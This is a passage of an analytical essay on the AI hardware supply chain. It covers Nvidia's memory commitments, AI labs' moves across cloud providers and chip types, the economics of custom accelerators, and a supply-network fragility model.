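Memory costs are also hurting device makers. Apple's gross margin, adjusted for tariff refunds, fell from about 48.1 percent in the June quarter to 46.9 percent in the September quarter, and its finance chief said memory accounted for more than the whole decline, according to Scott (2026), in *Nvidia's (NASDAQ: NVDA) $390 Billion Memory Stockpile*. HP, which has less power to raise prices, sold 16 percent fewer PCs in its latest quarter. Scott attributes much of the pressure to Nvidia, but cloud companies also buy huge amounts of ordinary DRAM for their servers.

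If demand for accelerators fell, Nvidia would be left with more supply than it needed. Scott reports that about $203 billion of the October commitments fall in Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. The July figure for that year was $87 billion. Nvidia expects to grow by about 75 percent in fiscal 2028. Its revenue for fiscal 2027 should be about $424 billion if it meets its forecast of $130 billion for the last quarter (Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The table compares the commitments with what Nvidia would spend on making its products if that cost stayed at 25 percent of revenue.

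| Revenue growth in fiscal 2028 | Revenue | Cost of products | Commitments beyond that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $741 billion | $185 billion | $18 billion |
| 30% | $551 billion | $138 billion | $65 billion |
| 0% | $424 billion | $106 billion | $97 billion |
| −30% | $297 billion | $74 billion | $129 billion |

Nvidia has therefore already committed to about as much as its own growth forecast requires. The last column overstates the likely loss, because some of the money pays for factories and parts that Nvidia would use in later years. Nvidia can also cancel or reschedule some supplies before it places firm orders, but this may cost extra. It could resell ordinary memory, but probably at a low price if AI demand has just collapsed.

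Nvidia could absorb a large mistake in judging demand. With zero growth and current margins, it would earn about $280 billion in operating profit, nearly three times the excess commitments. It also misjudged demand in mid-2022, when sales of gaming chips fell and it took a charge of $1.34 billion, a fifth of that quarter's revenue, mostly for excess inventory.

Tom's Hardware reports that Huang had apparently begun to doubt whether the buying could continue. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026) reports that he resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. He must now decide whether to keep adding to the contracts he signed.

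### Adding clouds

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. Anthropic never depended as heavily on one company. It named Google its preferred cloud provider in February 2023, and that September Amazon became its primary provider and agreed to invest up to $4 billion in it. The table lists the main changes since then.

| Date | Change | Reason given at the time | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
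| June 2024 | OpenAI starts using Oracle's computers through Microsoft's cloud platform | More capacity | Scarcity |
| January 2025 | Microsoft swaps exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity | OpenAI wants to build more capacity for research and training | Scarcity |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI adds Google | Growing need for computing power | Scarcity |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal | Part of the agreement on OpenAI's restructuring | Law |
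| October 2025 | Anthropic orders up to a million Google TPUs | Price, performance and capacity | Cost and scarcity |
| November 2025 | OpenAI adds Amazon | Immediate access to Nvidia GPUs | Scarcity |
| November 2025 | Anthropic adds Microsoft | More capacity, and access to Microsoft's business customers | Scarcity and sales |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus computers | Higher limits on customers' use of Claude | Scarcity |

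A shortage of computing power explains these purchases better than rivalry with suppliers does. The Information reported in October 2024 that OpenAI's finance chief had told shareholders Microsoft wasn't supplying computing power fast enough. And if the companies had been avoiding rivals, OpenAI would not have bought from Google, nor Anthropic from the owner of xAI. The stated reasons may still leave out distrust, since companies rarely announce that they distrust a supplier, and Microsoft had listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report.

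OpenAI's contracts have changed more than its spending. In the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined, most of the direct cost of its services still went to Microsoft. Anthropic has spread its purchases further. Its four largest disclosed contracts, averaged over their life, send about 34 percent of the annual payments to Google, 30 percent to SpaceX, 22 percent to Amazon and 14 percent to Microsoft. But the SpaceX payments could end in three months.

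Using several clouds protects a lab when one of them breaks down. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted many websites and apps, but CNBC reported that it did not affect Claude because Anthropic could use other providers. The protection is weaker in a long outage, because the remaining clouds have few idle machines during a shortage. Anthropic would lose most of the computing power that the failed provider supplied until it could rent more.

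Several clouds may also share a weakness. By November 2026, racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, Blackwood reports. A lab that rented Vera Rubin machines from all five would still depend on one accelerator. In 2024 a design flaw in Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, lowered yields and delayed deliveries, and changing clouds would not have helped anyone waiting for Blackwell chips.

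Anthropic is better protected here because it uses Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang told analysts in November 2025 that Anthropic was using Nvidia's chips for the first time (VectorShift), although Anthropic had named Nvidia GPUs as one of its three chip platforms a month earlier. But using three kinds of chip did not protect Anthropic from Hegseth's order.

Each new cloud contract also makes the lab's finances more fragile. A lab that commits to minimum payments to three cloud providers is less likely to run short of computing power, but it must still make those payments if its revenue falls.

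### Moving software off Nvidia's chips

A lab can move between two clouds that rent out Nvidia GPUs without changing much of its software. Moving to another kind of chip takes more work. Programmers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, and that description is fairly portable, but a compiler then turns it into instructions for a particular chip.

The compiler's instructions are often too slow for the most heavily used calculations, so engineers write the code for those calculations by hand, as small programs called kernels. A kernel for an Nvidia GPU typically uses CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, developed since 2007, and relies on the size and speed of that GPU's memories. TPUs and Trainium have different memories and different units for multiplying numbers, so engineers have to write and tune new kernels for them.

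They also have to divide the model differently. In Nvidia's NVL72 cabinet, every GPU has a fast connection to the other 71. Google links thousands of TPUs in a grid, where each chip connects directly only to its neighbours. A division that works well in the cabinet may leave TPUs waiting for data.

The last job is to check that the model still gives the same answers, because chips and compilers round numbers differently. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how this can go wrong. On TPUs, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic sometimes made Claude drop the most probable next token. Fixing the mismatch exposed a separate compiler bug, which was hard to find because it gave wrong results only under certain conditions. That bug was specific to TPUs, so using several types of chip made faults more common but also kept this one from affecting all of Claude's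 users.

Whether supporting a second kind of chip saves money depends on how much computing a customer moves to it. Suppose the software costs $100 million a year to maintain and the chip is 20 percent cheaper to use. A lab that moves $5 billion of computing saves $1 billion, or $900 million after paying for the software. A start-up that moves $50 million saves only $10 million, so it loses $90 million overall. The break-even point is $500 million of computing a year. Large labs can therefore reduce their dependence on Nvidia much more easily than most of their customers can.

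### Designing one's own chips

In 2013, Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its computing capacity. Google began using its own TPU chips in its data centres in 2015. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs the same year and claims that its Trainium2 chip offers 30 to 40 percent better value than comparable GPUs. OpenAI announced its chip with Broadcom in October 2025.

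The main attraction of designing a custom chip is avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. In February 2025, Reuters reported industry estimates that one version of a large AI chip could cost $500 million to design, and that software and supporting parts could double this. Suppose the total is $1 billion, an Nvidia accelerator costs $40,000, and an equally good custom chip costs $20,000, including the design partner's fee. The customer saves $20,000 per chip and recovers its investment after 50,000 chips.

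If the custom chip did only 60 percent as much work, the customer would need 1.67 of them to replace one Nvidia accelerator, at a cost of about $33,300. The saving would shrink to $6,700, and the customer would have to buy 250,000 custom chips to break even. A company the size of Google or OpenAI can buy that many, but a poor design could eliminate the saving.

A credible alternative can lower a buyer's costs even before the buyer uses it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI had cut the cost of its Nvidia machines by about 30 percent without deploying any TPUs, because the threat of switching had brought it better terms.

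Custom designs leave most of the physical supply chain unchanged, as the table shows.

| Accelerator | Nvidia | Broadcom | TSMC | The three HBM makers | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google TPU | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium3 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's chip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cerebras | No | No | Yes | No, memory is on the chip | Yes |

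A company with its own chip is therefore safer if Nvidia raises prices, delays a product or favours other customers, but it has almost no extra protection if TSMC stops production. It also competes with Nvidia for the same wafers and packaging, so making more TPUs can reduce the supply of GPUs until TSMC expands.

Google, OpenAI and Meta all use Broadcom to help design their chips, so design problems or the loss of key engineers at Broadcom could delay three rivals to Nvidia's chips at once. Google has brought in the Taiwanese company MediaTek as a second design partner, which reduces the risk only for Google.

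Suppliers' financing can also undo a lab's efforts to spread its purchases, as Nvidia's guarantees did at OpenAI's Ohio campus.

### Why companies buy too little protection

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Matthew Elliott, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Leduc, 2022) models a general version of the problem. A product needs several inputs, and each company can buy each input from several suppliers. Any link between two companies may fail. Companies can pay to make their own links more reliable, for instance by keeping stocks or watching suppliers more closely.

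Suppose every company needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If a link works with probability x and a supplier can produce with probability r, that supplier delivers with probability xr. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)². The company needs both inputs, so in a very long supply chain, where every stage is equally reliable,

r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

When x falls below 27/32, or about 84.4 percent, the only solution to this equation is r = 0, so production collapses. Just above that level, companies can still produce about 79 percent of the time. The table compares a very long chain with one of five stages whose raw materials are always available.

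| Chance that a link works | Companies able to produce, five stages | Companies able to produce, very long chain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | 0% |

The accelerator supply chain has closer to five stages than infinitely many, so a slight deterioration is unlikely to make it collapse completely. But the same change does more damage as links get weaker. A fall from 95 to 90 percent reduces the five-stage chain's output by about 2 percent, while a fall from 85 to 80 percent lowers it by 16 points.

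Elliott, Golub and Leduc show that companies may invest so little in their supply links that the whole network ends up at the edge of collapse. A company that strengthens a link also protects its customers and their customers, but it earns only part of that benefit. Someone planning for the whole network would never stop at that point, because a little more investment would prevent an enormous loss.

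For example, a memory factory built for $15 billion, roughly the price of SK Hynix's new one at Cheongju, costs about $2 billion a year when written off over seven years, even if it stands idle. Suppose that, on average, keeping it in reserve would earn its owner $0.5 billion a year from sales during other makers' outages and save three accelerator companies $1 billion, $0.75 billion and $0.75 billion a year.

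The reserve is worth $3 billion a year to the four companies together, which is more than it costs. But the owner would lose $1.5 billion a year on it, and no single customer gains enough to cover that loss. The customers would have to share the cost, and each would prefer the others to pay. One customer could pay for exclusive use, but then the plant would protect only that customer.

The usual reply is that idle plants are too expensive in this industry. The owner of an unused memory line now forgoes gross margins of more than 80 percent, and the machines lose value while kept in reserve for a disaster that may never happen. Booms also end, and if the new factories create a glut in 2028, buyers will get spare capacity without having paid anyone to keep it, while any reserve plant would make the glut worse.

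This is a strong argument against building extra factories now, but memory makers have spare capacity when demand is weak and none during a boom, when losing a supplier does the most damage. Higher prices after an accident should reward anyone who has kept a reserve, but long fixed-price contracts limit this. Government subsidies don't provide a reserve either. The US CHIPS Act has supported new plants for TSMC, Samsung and Micron, which spreads production to more places, but the companies intend to run those plants at full capacity.

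The model also fits large buyers less well, because it assumes many small companies, none of which can affect the network alone. Nvidia buys so much memory and packaging that it keeps a large part of the benefit when it pays for new capacity, and its $390 billion of commitments suggest it knows this. The model better describes cheap inputs such as T-glass. A fire at Nittobo would hurt every accelerator maker, but none has an obvious duty to pay for a second source.

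### Which dependencies have changed alliances

The ranking below orders dependencies by how clearly they have made companies add, drop or change partners, not by how much damage each could do.

| Rank | Dependency | Effect on alliances so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too little finished computing capacity | Repeated changes: OpenAI added Oracle, Google and Amazon, and Anthropic added Microsoft and SpaceX |
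| 2 | Nvidia's prices and limited supply | Anthropic greatly expanded its use of TPUs and Trainium; OpenAI turned to AMD and Broadcom |
| 3 | Labs' lack of cheap credit | OpenAI tied its Ohio campus to Nvidia in return for guarantees |
| 4 | OpenAI's legal structure | One large change, when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025 |
| 5 | High-bandwidth memory | Samsung won business from SK Hynix, but Nvidia still buys from all three makers |
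| 6 | Government orders | Some customers left Anthropic or considered it, but no cloud provider did |
| 7 | TSMC and Taiwan | Tesla ordered chips from Samsung, but the leading accelerators have stayed at TSMC |
| 8 | The solvency of a large lab | None, because no large lab has failed |
| 9 | ASML | None, because there is nobody else to buy from |

The first two causes overlap, since labs often wanted both more capacity and a lower price. The order of the middle rows is debatable. The agreement on OpenAI's structure affected more money than the Ohio guarantees, but it happened only once and gave OpenAI something it wanted for commercial reasons.

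Companies have mostly changed suppliers where another could deliver within months. OpenAI could rent from Oracle while it kept using Microsoft, so it risked little by trying. A chip designer that leaves TSMC has to redo its design years before production and may get worse yields, while its rivals stay with the better manufacturer. Fear of a blockade hasn't yet persuaded Nvidia or Google to take that risk with a leading accelerator. A large order for a leading accelerator at Intel or Samsung would be the first good evidence that this fear had become strong enough to change their decisions.
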